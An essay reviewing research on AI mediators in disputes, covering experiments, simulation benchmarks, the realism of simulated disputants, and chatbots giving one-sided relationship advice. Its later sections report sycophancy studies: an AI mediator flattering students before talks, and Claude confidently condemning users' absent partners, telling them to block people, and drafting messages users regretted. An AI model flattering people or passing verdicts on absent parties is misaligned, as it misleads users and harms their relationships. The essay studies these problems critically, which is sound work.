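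The evidence on emotion is better. GPT-4.1 read each message and divided one point among six emotions and a neutral category. One seller's message, "NO REFUND ALL SALES ARE FINAL PERIOD", scored 0.9 for anger. Hale and Gratch added up the scores for anger, fear and sadness, then compared the totals for the seller's messages directly before and after each intervention.

A simple before-and-after comparison would make any mediator look more effective than it is, because mediators tend to step in when tempers peak, and tempers often cool after a peak anyway. To account for this, Hale and Gratch had the small model mark where it would have intervened in the unmediated disputes. Negative emotion did not fall significantly after those points, so the drop after the AI mediator's messages was probably more than ordinary cooling. Compassion and joy also rose after the mediator's messages, from 0.09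 to 0.14, though the three groups did not differ significantly on this measure.

The weak point is the model's emotion ratings. When people scored 50 of the same messages, their average ratings agreed moderately with the model's for anger (a correlation of 0.58) but hardly at all for sadness (0.10) or fear (0.03). The result is best read as being about anger in the very next message. A seller who has just received two concrete proposals will probably respond to them, and the response may contain fewer angry words even if the seller is as angry as before.

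Still, a calmer message can matter if the other side responds calmly too. RSI's *How Well Can an AI Facilitator Recognize Emotions During Dispute Resolution* summarises an earlier study by some of the same researchers, in which anger led to more anger over the course of a dispute, and compassion expressed early led to more compassion.

### Who proposes the terms

The AI mediator suggested trades far more often than the human mediators did. In one message, it proposed that either the buyer post a brief apology while the seller took down or updated the review and gave a 20% store credit, or the buyer return the jersey for a full refund and both post neutral updates. A typical suggestion from a human mediator was that both sides "will have to make some compromises", with no specific terms for them to accept.

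In disputes with a lot of room for trades, pairs with an AI mediator won more points together than pairs with a human mediator, but the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.056). The sellers' individual gain was significant (p = 0.04), while the buyers' was not (p = 0.16). This analysis left out the unmediated disputes, so it can't show that pairs with an AI mediator achieve more joint gains than pairs without a mediator. Hale and Gratch also didn't test whether the mediator's suggestions caused the gains.

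Unlike real mediators, these could also read both sides' private points. Anyone who knows that the buyer gives 57 points to the refund and 14 to the review can quickly work out a trade. Much of a real mediator's job is finding out what people want, which they may be hiding or may not know themselves. The sellers here did not seem very sure of what they wanted either. When Hale and Gratch asked them again after the dispute, their new rankings matched the old ones only moderately.

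The AI mediator was instructed to be neutral and seek a voluntary agreement, and nobody told it to propose terms often. It still behaved like an evaluative mediator, proposing terms at more than a third of its openings. Users may object to this. In *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (2026), 12 university students tried an AI mediator in a scripted team disagreement. They liked how it reorganised a scattered discussion, but the more actively it guided a team, the more its neutrality came into question. This evidence is limited because the sample was small and the disagreement was not the students' own.

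Good terms also do not always settle a dispute. In one of the human-mediated disputes, the mediator asked whether the seller would consider a refund if the buyer returned the jersey. The seller gladly agreed, and the buyer agreed to return it. But the seller also wanted an apology, the buyer refused to apologize without an admission of fault, and the dispute ended in a walk-away.

### An AI buyer

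A language model, GPT-4o, played the buyer in all 164 disputes. Hale and Gratch chose this because impasses in the original project typically arose when a seller answered a buyer's anger with anger, but many human buyers never got angry. Using a model gave them more disputes that needed a mediator.

Using GPT-4o as the buyer also limits what the experiment can show about mediation. Only one person in each dispute had emotions for the mediator to regulate, and GPT-4o's reaction to a message is weak evidence of how a cheated customer would react. Using GPT-4o also seems to have changed the disputes themselves, since more than half ended in impasse without a mediator, compared with about one in five in the original project.

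In this study, "better than a human" means better than an untrained crowd worker with a page of instructions. Trained mediators might have done much better, or they might have struggled with the format, in which disputants exchange short typed messages with people they will never meet.

### Messages judged by outsiders

Earlier studies did not let the AI mediator speak to disputants. In *Robots in the Middle*, Tan, Westermann and colleagues (2024) wrote 50 disputes of four messages each, about things like lost parcels and barking dogs. GPT-4o and the researchers each chose from 13 types of intervention in a Canadian government guide and wrote a message. Other members of the team then compared the results without knowing which came from GPT-4o.

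The model's choice of intervention was better than the human's in 22 cases, worse in 19 and tied in 9, so it was as good or better in 62% of cases but had only a narrow lead. The gap was larger for the messages, where the model's were as good or better in 84% of cases and strictly better in 60%, partly because the human writers tended to name a culprit or dictate a solution. In a quarrel over an embarrassing photo, a human wrote, "B, you must delete the picture", while the model suggested that B post a different one that both found funny. None of the writers or judges had trained in mediation, and none spoke English as a first language, which gave a fluent model an advantage. The study is also dated as evidence about current systems, since GPT-4o is several generations behind them.

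*AI-Mediated Dispute Resolution* (Hale, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined similar questions using jersey disputes that people had already finished, and *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?* (Hale, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account. GPT-4 processed 1,782 two-person disputes one exchange at a time and rated the need to intervene without access to the outcomes. Its ratings averaged 5.5 in disputes that ended in impasse and 3.2 in those that settled, and were higher when the disputants had reported more frustration. These averages include the last few exchanges, when failure is easy to spot, so they overstate how early the ratings would have flagged a dispute as failing.

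The team then showed 106 people an intervention by the model and one by an untrained human in the same dispute. Seventy-one voted for the model's and 35 for the human's. But the voters were observers with nothing at stake, and a message that seems wise to them can still annoy the person who has to give up the money.

A second experiment in the 2026 paper gave each of 98 pairs of human disputants an untrained human mediator. Disputes settled 81% of the time when the mediator said anything and 77% when the mediator stayed silent, a difference that chance could easily explain. The mediators rated their own help more highly than the disputants did.

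Hale and colleagues then asked GPT-4o where it would have stepped in, and scored each human mediator by how closely their timing matched. In the half of disputes with the closest match, 11% ended in impasse, against 29% in the other half. Hale and colleagues take this as a sign of the model's promise, but there is a simpler explanation. The score counts mismatches over a whole dispute, so a short, friendly dispute in which neither the human nor the model chose to step in counts as a perfect match. Such disputes usually settle anyway. The result doesn't show that a novice who copied the model would do better, and they call for a study that puts an AI mediator between two people.

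### Finding out what each side wants

A real mediator that can't look up the disputants' points has to ask about them. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, tested this approach with people on both sides. The 344 participants negotiated the sale of a web domain in pairs. In half of the experiment, the deal they struck was final. In the other half, a language model interviewed each person in confidence about their interests and proposed a revised deal, which replaced the first only if both accepted it.

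People who got the second round were more satisfied with their final agreement, by 0.74 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 1.11), and thought it fairer. This is the best experimental evidence that a model can usefully mediate between two people. The design is also safe, because anyone who disliked the proposal could keep the deal they had. But part of the extra satisfaction may come from being interviewed, since the comparison group had no interview.

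Disputes also differ from sales. As Hale and colleagues point out in the *KODIS* paper, people making a deal want a future gain and can go to another partner, while disputants are responding to a past wrong and are stuck with each other. Anger tends to win concessions in deals but provoke retaliation in disputes. Marta and Joel have no first agreement to improve on, so the method could help them only after they had reached one, for example by finding that Joel would rather pay more and have six weeks to do it.

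Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, studied private interviews before a negotiation, a step that mediators often skip for lack of time. Their experiment is one of the few to compare a model with professional mediators. Students imagined a dispute with two flatmates over chores, guests and quiet hours. They spent eight to ten minutes preparing to negotiate, 20 with an AI system and 18 with a human mediator. The system used separate model calls to predict what the student cared about, write the next question, check that question before the student saw it, and summarise the conversation for a human mediator.

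After the talk, both groups trusted their mediator more and were more confident of a good outcome. The AI system estimated the students' preferences more accurately, with a typical error of 0.61 compared with 0.95 for the professionals. Neither kind of mediator made students feel more ready to understand the other side.

The more worrying result concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the person it is talking to. Some affirmation of the student appeared in 36.6% of the AI system's messages and 18.9% of the professionals'. Students who had talked to the AI system rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before (up 0.20 on a five-point scale), while those who had talked to a human rated them as less important (down 0.36). The groups were small, so it is only a plausible guess that flattery caused this difference. If the guess is right, a model that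 privately assures both Marta and Joel that their positions are reasonable will make them both more stubborn going into the joint session.

The checking step had rejected only 2.6% of messages and missed the problem, because each friendly remark was harmless on its own. Bergen and Kraus rewrote the instructions to demand less validation and more challenge, for example by asking what the student would do if a flatmate saw things completely differently. They also made the checker stricter, and it then rejected 22.2% of messages. With 22 new students, affirmation fell to 16.8%. The students' confidence in negotiating still rose, but their trust in the mediator no longer increased significantly, so a less agreeable mediator may gain less trust. No one in either study went on to negotiate, so it is unknown whether the preparation helped.

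### Couples with their own quarrels

The eBay studies suggested that a mediator might stop an angry message before the other person reads it and let the writer rephrase. Chan, Lan and colleagues (2026) tried a similar approach with real couples in *SpeakSoftly*. When their chat application detects verbal aggression, it holds the message back and prompts the writer to reconsider. It coaches each partner separately, so it is not a mediator.

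In the controlled part of the study, 31 people discussed real disagreements with their partners in four 16-minute chats. One chat had no help, one used a bare warning, one used a short, neutral suggestion for rewording, and one used a longer, warmer suggestion. Participants rated their communication at a median of 5.0 out of 7 without help and 5.7 with either kind of suggestion. The bare warning made no significant difference. Suggesting a rewording seems to help more than telling people they are being rude, though nobody independent scored the chats.

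Most people preferred the warmer version in these sessions. Seven couples then used the application at home for four weeks, and some participants found they had no patience for long text during an argument and did better with the short version. Seven couples can't settle the matter, especially as they were free to take their most sensitive arguments elsewhere. But the finding is a reason to be wary of designing an AI mediator by asking calm people which messages they like. One participant also worried that detailed suggestions could make partners "lose our own words", which in a dispute would leave Joel unsure whether he was reading Marta's words or the machine's.

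In *ASIDE* (2026), ten couples revisited an old argument by text after it had cooled. Each partner corrected a model's guesses about what they had been thinking and feeling, and then the two compared versions. The study was exploratory and too small to measure an effect, but its procedure is worth borrowing because a mediator's wrong guess about people's feelings does less damage when they can correct it.

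### Group deliberation

The best-known AI mediator, the Habermas Machine, works on a different problem, which is helping groups find common ground on social or political questions. Tessler and colleagues presented it in *Science* in 2024. As Bergen and Kraus describe it, language models write candidate statements for a group, then rank them by how much each member is likely to agree. Groups that used it found common ground more often than groups with human mediators.

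This is deliberation rather than dispute mediation, because the group's members have not injured each other and give up nothing by endorsing a shared statement. Marta and Joel might both endorse a good statement on the fair treatment of deposits and still disagree about who pays for the carpet.

Research on groups suggests that participants' approval can be a poor measure of how well AI facilitation works. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026), summing up recent live trials, reports that AI facilitation rarely improves consensus, though participants widely prefer to have it. Facilitation can also quietly steer the outcome and make people feel included without making participation more equal. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), which tested live facilitation of groups dividing money between charities, likewise notes that satisfaction can be a poor guide to how well a group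 performs. This caution applies to Yang and Nyarko's experiment, where satisfaction is one of the main outcomes, and to Bergen and Kraus's, where trust and confidence are.

### Real cases

Huang, Liu and Tang (2024), in *Using AI in Small-loan Mediation*, registered a field experiment with a mediation centre in China that would be larger than the laboratory studies. It would randomly assign 5,000 cases of unpaid loans, and in half of them the human mediator would receive a model's prediction of how likely the case was to settle. The registry entry lists no results, and even good results would provide little evidence about AI mediators, because the model never speaks to the parties. The design also carries a risk, since a mediator who reads that a case has a 10% chance of settling may stop trying.

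Companies have gone further than researchers. MedAItion's *Meet Adri*, based on an interview with the founder of Dyspute.ai, describes the company's commercial AI mediator, Adri, which handles everyday claims such as withheld deposits. Adri interviews each party in a private chat, then immediately proposes a settlement, and both sides vote on it. The first version had no human involved, and a large share of the testers said they would feel more comfortable if a human were involved. The company rebuilt it for professional mediators, who can read everything and step in when a case stalls.

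In much of the evidence from human mediation, asking for the parties' own ideas has worked better than opening with a proposal. Opening with a proposal may still suit a 200-pound claim between strangers who want it resolved quickly. The founder says pilot programmes with mediation providers are only beginning to produce data on real cases. Unless some comparable cases are handled without Adri, those data won't show how many of the disputes would have settled anyway.

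## Simulated disputes and automatic scoring of AI mediators

Hale and Gratch needed a human seller for each of their 164 disputes, and still had too few disputes to tell whether an AI mediator prevents impasses. In simulations, language models play the disputants, so researchers can run thousands of disputes and repeat the same one with and without a mediator. Another model can score the results. But the findings depend on how closely the simulated disputants resemble people and on the scorer's criteria for success.

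### From a hospital closure to a test case

*SoCRATES* (Yun, Park and colleagues, 2026) presents one of the most thorough of these tests. An AI research agent searched the web for real public disputes in eight areas, including health care, business and international relations, and GPT-5.4 turned each dispute into a fictional scenario. One scenario is based on the planned closure of Mount Sinai Beth Israel, a hospital in New York. In it, a hospital operator and a state regulator must settle four topics: emergency care after the closure, investment in other hospitals, protection for staff, and accountability for cutting services too early. Each topic has a short list of options. On accountability, one option includes a public apology from the chief executive and another rules out any apology.

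Each side also has private instructions that set out its objective, its fallback if talks fail, its position on each topic, and how it divides 100 points among the topics by importance. DeepSeek-V3.2 played all the disputants, writing a private thought and then a public message on each turn. Talks ended when everyone accepted the terms, someone walked away, or the conversation reached 100 turns.

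Yun and colleagues ran each candidate scenario three times without a mediator and kept it only if all three runs ended in impasse. This left 40 scenarios, five for each area. They then made 14 variants of each by changing one thing at a time: the disputants' negotiating style, number, length of shared history, emotional reactivity, or cultural background. Including the originals, each mediator faced 600 disputes.

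The mediator sees the background, the topics and the conversation, but not the private instructions. After every message it decides whether to speak and, if so, writes one message that everyone can read. It must infer from the conversation what each side cares about, whereas the mediators in the jersey experiment could look up both sides' points.

### Consensus gain

When the talks are over, DeepSeek-V3.2 reads the conversation again as a scorer, one topic at a time. It finds the turns where the disputants discussed the topic and rates their agreement at each of these from 1 to 5. Between those turns the rating stays the same. Yun and colleagues rescale the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and average them across topics. They do the same for a matching run without a mediator, then calculate:

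consensus gain = (S_med − S_unmed) / (1 − S_unmed) × 100

S_med and S_unmed are the final scores with and without the mediator. Suppose two disputants reach 0.40 on their own and 0.60 with a mediator. Alone, they fall 0.60 short of full agreement. The mediator closes 0.20 of that gap, so the gain is 0.20 / 0.60, or 33.3%.

Dividing by the remaining gap makes different scenarios easier to compare, but it magnifies harm in disputes that were nearly settled. If a mediator lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.70, the gain is −200, although the score has again changed by only 0.20. A few results like this can considerably lower a model's average.

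### How eight models scored

The table also includes timeliness and effectiveness. Timeliness is how soon the mediator speaks after agreement drops, with 100 for an immediate response and 0 for no response within ten turns. Effectiveness is the percentage of the remaining gap that closes in the five turns after a mediator's message.

| Mediator | Turns with an intervention | Timeliness | Effectiveness | Consensus gain |
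|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 22.6% | 79.9 | 24.6 | 34.4 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 22.6% | 80.9 | 24.6 | 33.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 16.1% | 75.8 | 23.1 | 31.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.8% | 76.4 | 24.6 | 30.7 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 16.4% | 79.0 | 18.1 | 21.0 |
| Nemotron-3-120B | 14.6% | 72.0 | 19.2 | 20.4 |
| Solar-Pro-3 | 32.3% | 84.6 | 16.7 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 31.1% | 84.6 | 19.7 | 15.7 |

The best model closed only about a third of the gap. The average gain across all eight models was 41.3 in transactional disputes, such as those between buyers and sellers, but 19.0 in legal disputes and 16.6 in disputes inside organisations. Much of the earlier research used transactional disputes, including the jersey quarrel, so it may overstate how well AI mediators would do in other kinds of dispute. Every model did worse when both disputants were emotionally reactive, and larger models did not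 reliably handle this better.

These scores cover mostly small or open models from the first half of 2026. For example, Yun and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini as a mediator, but not the full GPT-5.4. Stronger models have come out since, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, but nobody seems to have published their scores on this benchmark. The ranking of the eight models is fairly reliable, since it barely changed across three runs of the original scenarios.

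All eight models did better in the original scenarios than across all 15 conditions. Qwen3-235B, for example, had a median gain of 55.8 in the originals and 30.7 overall. Yun and colleagues attribute such drops to the models' difficulty in adapting to different disputants. But they had chosen the original scenarios because talks without a mediator failed three times in a row, and some of those failures were probably due to chance. If the failed runs also serve as the comparison, a mediator that has no effect will still seem to help. They did not filter the variants this way, so the selection may explain part of the drop.

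The formula may also explain why gains fell by 13.8 to 66.8 points when the disputants were accommodating, even though that should make a mediator's job easier. Accommodating people may come close to agreement without help, and small setbacks lower the score most when the disputants are already close.

### When to step in

Solar-Pro-3 and Qwen3-30B spoke most often and started earliest but had the lowest gains. Their high timeliness scores are weak evidence of good timing, because a mediator that speaks on a third of all turns will usually speak soon after any drop in agreement. Speaking rarely did not guarantee success either, as Nemotron-3-120B shows.

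The mediator's messages helped most early on when disputants were competitive or reactive, perhaps because positions had not yet hardened. Later messages helped more when the dispute had three parties or a long history. Yun and colleagues suggest that a summary is more useful once the discussion has become complicated.

*PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a mediator helps, using six cases from Harvard's negotiation training materials with Claude Sonnet 4 playing the parties. A generic mediator had simple instructions about when and how to speak. A "social" mediator first looked for misperceptions, strong emotions, faulty reasoning and breakdowns in communication, then chose a strategy. The table shows how much agreement rose between the first and last ten turns, in percentage points.

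| Disputants' style | No mediator | Generic mediator | Social mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing | 6.8 | 7.0 | 10.7 |
| No set style | 11.4 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
| Avoiding | 17.5 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
| Accommodating | 18.7 | 20.1 | 22.6 |

The social mediator seemed to help competitive disputants, but disputants who avoided contentious topics made more progress without a mediator. Each figure is an average of only 30 conversations, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. In a separate comparison of three models on one scenario, o4-mini, the slowest to respond, achieved about twice as much agreement as Claude Sonnet 4, the fastest.

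In *CC-MEDIATION*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the timing of a mediator's intervention separately from its content. They used GPT-4o-mini to write 1,661 dialogues between people from different countries. In one, Ryan from Cyprus and Mia from Singapore argue about what makes a good neighbour. The speakers begin with neutral conversation, and an instruction from the researchers starts the conflict at a chosen turn. The researchers then gave six models a set of test dialogues and asked them to identify the turn at which a mediator should step in.

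The six models named the right turn between 11% and 36% of the time, while picking at random among the six possible turns would succeed about 17% of the time. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made five of the models less accurate. Five of the six models usually chose too early a turn, wherever the conflict began, which fits the earlier finding that models favour joining online discussions more often than people do. But the models are old (they include Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash), and the test counts a choice as wrong even if it misses by a single turn.

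Training on similar dialogues raised the accuracy of three small models to 92–98%. This suggests that training can correct poor timing, although the models may only have learned to recognise how quarrels start in GPT-4o-mini's simulated dialogues.

The experiment also showed that automatic scoring can reward a mediator for intervening too early. Before this training, Gemma-2-9B's premature interventions scored 0.99 on a measure of lasting improvement, while its well-timed ones scored 0.66. When the model spoke before the planned conflict, the simulation continued without the instruction that would have started it, so the model got credit for the calm that followed even though it had prevented nothing.

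### Culture

Lee and colleagues score attitudes toward cultural differences rather than agreement. Their six-stage scale runs from failing to notice these differences to combining several cultural perspectives. Mediation succeeds if a person who treats their own culture as the standard comes to accept another as equally valid. This suits a quarrel about values better than counting settlements would, but Lee and colleagues caution that an accepting remark may only be politeness or a way to save face.

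In SoCRATES, Yun and colleagues gave simulated disputants an American, Chinese or Korean identity by adding a summary of that country's scores on dimensions such as individualism and acceptance of hierarchy. Mediators' gains fell as the disputants' profiles moved away from American norms, though culture mattered less than emotion or negotiating style. All the disputants wrote in English, and a national average describes few actual people. The drop could come from the mediators or from the way DeepSeek simulates Chinese and Korean disputants. The result justifies testing mediators with people from China and Korea, but it doesn't show that mediators serve them badly.

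Benchmarks also contain cultural assumptions about good mediation. *ProMediConv* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs dialogues from 972 real cases in Chinese books on mediation and labels the mediators' strategies, most of which came from official Chinese manuals. These strategies include asking a disputant's close friend to help, combining legal with moral arguments, and telling a young couple there is no need to dwell on who was right. Observers in the Maryland court studies might well have recorded some of these as directing. A model that learns to mediate from these cases may seem intrusive to people who expect a facilitative mediator.

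### Real quarrels, simulated replies

*From Moderation to Mediation* (Li, Alnaibari and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models on real arguments from 737 Reddit threads. The models assessed the fairness and emotional triggers of each argument and wrote messages to calm it. A model then scored the results against principles that other models had drafted for each thread and people had checked. All twelve models averaged between 7.8 and 8.4 out of 10, so the scores hardly distinguish a small open model from a leading commercial one.

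The team also inserted messages from six open models into the threads and had a small language model write the users' next replies. Toxic wording and exclamation marks decreased, but argumentativeness barely changed. A toxicity score alone would not have shown that the simulated users became more polite without becoming much more willing to agree.

The models' messages were longer and harder to read than human mediators' messages from an earlier dataset. The human mediators asked more questions and addressed people as "you" more often. The two sets of messages came from different threads, which may explain some of the difference. Length is still worth controlling in an AI mediator, because some of the couples who tried a message-coaching application at home had no patience for long text during an argument.

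### Do simulated disputants behave like angry people?

Yun and colleagues checked whether DeepSeek-V3.2 followed its emotional instructions. People compared pairs of conversations and picked the more reactive disputant. Their choices matched the instructions 87% of the time. Telling the model to be volatile therefore does make the simulated disputant more volatile, but it may not behave the way volatile people do.

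In *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue*, Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models act out the jersey dispute and compared the results with 248 disputes between people. The models expressed more anger on average, with scores of about 0.47 for GPT-4.1 and 0.65 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 0.29 for people. Yet the models' anger varied less from one dispute to the next. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost never walked away, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 53% of disputes. A mediator could therefore look much better or worse depending on which model plays the disputants. The people were also playing a role, so even a perfect match would not show that a model behaves like someone who has really lost money.

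Models also differ from people in how personality affects a dispute. *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) found that people high in neuroticism, a tendency towards worry and other negative emotions, were less likely to accept an offer. In models given matching personality descriptions, extraversion and agreeableness had the stronger effects. Testing a mediator on a range of simulated personalities may therefore reveal little about which people it will fail.

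Outside disputes, simulated people tend to be too easy to deal with. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people act as customers in tasks where language models normally take that role. The simulated customers were more cooperative, gave complete information sooner, and quietly changed course after an AI agent's mistake instead of pushing back. This made the agents look more successful than they were with people. The best of 31 simulators scored 76.0 out of 100 for resemblance to people, while separate groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. More capable models were not always better simulators.

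Simulated mediation shows signs of the same problem. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, asked legal experts to reconstruct how 20 real cases might have gone, then had experts compare these versions with simulated ones. Most comparisons were ties, which Chen and colleagues take as evidence that the simulation is reliable. But the experts thought the simulated parties communicated more effectively in half of the cases, and the reconstructed parties in 5%. They also more often preferred the simulated parties for avoiding offensive language. A mediator faces an easier test when the parties behave better than lawyers expect.

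So simulated disputants can use angrier language than people but behave more compliantly, and making them angrier would not necessarily make them less compliant. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) studied pushback using real chatbot conversations in which the assistant had either challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Among real users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. One simulator, GPT-6 Luna, pushed back 27.1% of the time in both situations. Its reaction depended more on whether the assistant was correct than on whether the assistant agreed with the user, and it sometimes disputed the belief it was supposed to hold.

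A simulated Joel of this kind might concede as soon as the mediator gave the right price for a carpet, whereas the real Joel might resent the correction and become more stubborn. Another GPT simulator and two Claude simulators came closer to matching real users' sensitivity to being challenged, but they pushed back too often overall. Developers therefore need to check each simulator separately, especially if they also use its reactions as a training reward. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) examines that use.

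Yun and colleagues repeated part of the SoCRATES test with Qwen3-235B instead of DeepSeek playing the disputants. The three mediators they retested scored differently than before but had much the same strengths and weaknesses. The pattern therefore isn't peculiar to DeepSeek, but DeepSeek and Qwen could both differ from people in the same way.

### How well the scorer agrees with experts

SoCRATES's scorer has a correlation with expert ratings of agreement of 0.82 over the course of a conversation and 0.80 at the end. ProMediate's scorer, which rates every topic at every turn, reached only 0.37 and 0.43 on the same conversations. The experts were two graduate students, not professional negotiators, but they agreed well with each other and a researcher with academic training in negotiation supervised them.

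A correlation of 0.82 means the scorer accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in the experts' ratings (0.82² ≈ 0.67). That is good enough for comparing averages over hundreds of disputes, but not for judging one conversation. The scorer could also be consistently too generous and still correlate highly with the experts' ratings.

When Yun and colleagues replaced the scorer, DeepSeek-V3.2, with Qwen3-235B, the two scorers agreed fairly well on consensus gain (a rank correlation of 0.79) but much less on timeliness (0.41). The timeliness figures are therefore the least reliable in the benchmark. DeepSeek-V3.2 also served as disputant and as one of the eight mediators. It came third as a mediator, so it had no obvious advantage, but using separate models would rule one out.

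### When agreement is the only outcome

A scorer can measure agreement accurately without measuring how good the mediation was. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate how intelligently each ProMediate message dealt with the problems in the conversation. The ratings were almost uncorrelated (0.01) with the change in agreement after the message. Liu and colleagues suggest that entrenched disputants reject good advice and that a good mediator sometimes has to bring hidden disagreements into the open. Another possibility is that GPT-4.1 gives high ratings to messages that merely sound perceptive.

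Chen and colleagues measured four outcomes in AgentMediation, their simulation of 330 Chinese civil disputes: whether everyone accepted the final terms, how satisfied they were, how far they converged, and how likely the dispute was to end up in court. Only 11% of cases settled when all the disputants were competitive, compared with 97% when all were accommodating and 99% when all were collaborative, meaning that they pursued both sides' interests. Accommodating and collaborative disputants had nearly the same consensus scores, 75.5 and 76.3 out of 100, but the accommodating ones were less satisfied, scoring 53.4 compared with 61.1.

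Chen and colleagues call this "surface-level consensus", in which people agree outwardly but remain dissatisfied. The result shows that two sets of disputes can score equally well on agreement but differ on another measure, though a model's report of satisfaction is not evidence of how a person would feel.

Satisfaction is also the hardest of these outcomes to score. Chen and colleagues compared their scorer with legal experts using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.67 for the risk of litigation, 0.52 for consensus and 0.36 for satisfaction. The experts agreed with each other no better on satisfaction (0.34), so a more capable scorer might not solve the problem. Dissatisfaction may not show in a transcript, particularly when someone gives in to keep the peace.

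Wei and colleagues instead measure how far each party's attitude moves during the mediation and average the changes. This captures progress in disputes that don't settle, but the average doesn't show who moved. If Marta moves two steps and Joel none, the score is the same as if each had moved one.

SoCRATES's consensus score has a similar weakness because it gives every topic equal weight. If Marta assigns 80 of her points to the money and 20 to an apology, settling only the apology raises the score as much as settling only the money. The scenarios already record each side's private points, so researchers could also calculate how many points each disputant gained from the final terms and report the lower of the two scores. This would show when a mediator reaches agreement by pressuring whichever side gives way more easily.

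## Evidence from chatbots that hear one side of a dispute

The mediators in those simulations could read what every disputant wrote. People who take a quarrel to an ordinary chatbot usually go alone, so the chatbot has only their account and can't check it. These conversations aren't mediation, but they show how language models respond to an aggrieved person's story, which an AI mediator also has to do.

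### How many people ask

About 15% of ChatGPT conversations ask for life advice, and nearly half of those concern relationships or other interpersonal problems, according to an internal OpenAI document that an employee shared with the New York Times. Faisal (2026) summarises the newspaper's report in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*. The figures imply that about 7% of all ChatGPT conversations concern interpersonal problems.

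The share for Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, is much lower. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) started with a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept one per user, leaving about 639,000. Users asked for personal guidance in roughly 6% of these, and 12% of those concerned relationships, or about 0.7% of the total.

Much of this tenfold gap may come from definitions. Anthropic counted only people who asked what they themselves should do, while OpenAI has not published its figure or its method. Claude's users also do a lot of programming. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found that software development made up about 40% of Claude conversations in one week of December 2025.

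Neither company counted quarrels separately, and "relationships" also covers questions such as how to talk to a crush. Michigan Public's *He said, she said, it said* (2025) cites a survey finding that almost half of Generation Z uses AI for dating advice, but that figure doesn't count disputes separately either. People clearly often ask chatbots about other people, but nobody has published a good estimate of how often they ask about a dispute.

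### Verdicts on an absent partner

Sharma and colleagues' January 2026 study found that Claude called users' partners "toxic", "narcissistic" or "abusive" in some conversations. The finding does not come from Anthropic's April 2026 guidance study, though press coverage can confuse the two. Faisal's article, for example, attributes the April study's 6% figure to the January study's data.

Sharma and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 rate 1.5 million conversations for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or severe on at least one of the three, compared with less than 1% in software development. In one group of severe cases, users asked questions such as "am I wrong" and "does he love me" over dozens or hundreds of exchanges. Claude answered with confident judgements of the partner's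 character and instructions such as "block them". The users rarely disputed these answers, and some ended relationships based on them.

The 8% covers every kind of distortion, so it doesn't show how often Claude condemned a partner. Some of the partners it condemned may really have been abusive, which nobody could check from a transcript. The ratings are also fairly coarse. More than 95% of them fell within one level of a human rater's, but the scale has only four levels, and one level separates a "mild" conversation from one that counts towards the 8%.

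Sharma and colleagues also describe about 50 cases in which users sent romantic interests, relatives or former partners messages that Claude had drafted or coached. Many of these users regretted it immediately, and a typical comment was "It wasn't me." Such regrets were very rare in the data as a whole, though most people who regret a message probably don't go back and tell the chatbot.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations rated moderate or severe. A company that trained its model on this user feedback alone would therefore risk encouraging the behaviour.

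### What Anthropic measured and changed

Anthropic's April study measured sycophancy with an automatic grader that checked whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, kept its praise in proportion and spoke frankly. The grader found sycophancy in 9% of all guidance conversations but in 25% of those about relationships. Relationship conversations made up about an eighth of the total and a third of the sycophantic ones. Claude commonly agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong, having heard only the user's account. It also helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness when they asked it to.

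Users pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Across all guidance conversations, sycophancy appeared in 18% of those with pushback and 9% of those without. Anthropic's explanation is that Claude's training to be helpful and empathetic makes it hard to stay neutral when a user objects and Claude has heard only one side. This is plausible, but part of the difference comes from the measure, which counts failing to hold a position as sycophancy, and Claude can only do that when someone has challenged it.

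For its next models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic identified how people had pushed Claude into agreeing with them, such as by criticising its first assessment or supplying large amounts of one-sided detail. It then created fictional relationship scenarios based on these patterns. Claude produced two responses to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's constitution, which specifies how Claude should behave.

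Anthropic then tested the new models on real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. Each new model received part of a conversation, with the earlier responses presented as its own. This is a hard test because Claude tends to stay consistent with what it has already written. In relationship guidance, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and it also improved in other areas. In one conversation, a user asked whether their texts were clingy. Sonnet 4.6, an older model, changed its answer back and forth under pressure. Opus 4.7 answered that the texts were not clingy, but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

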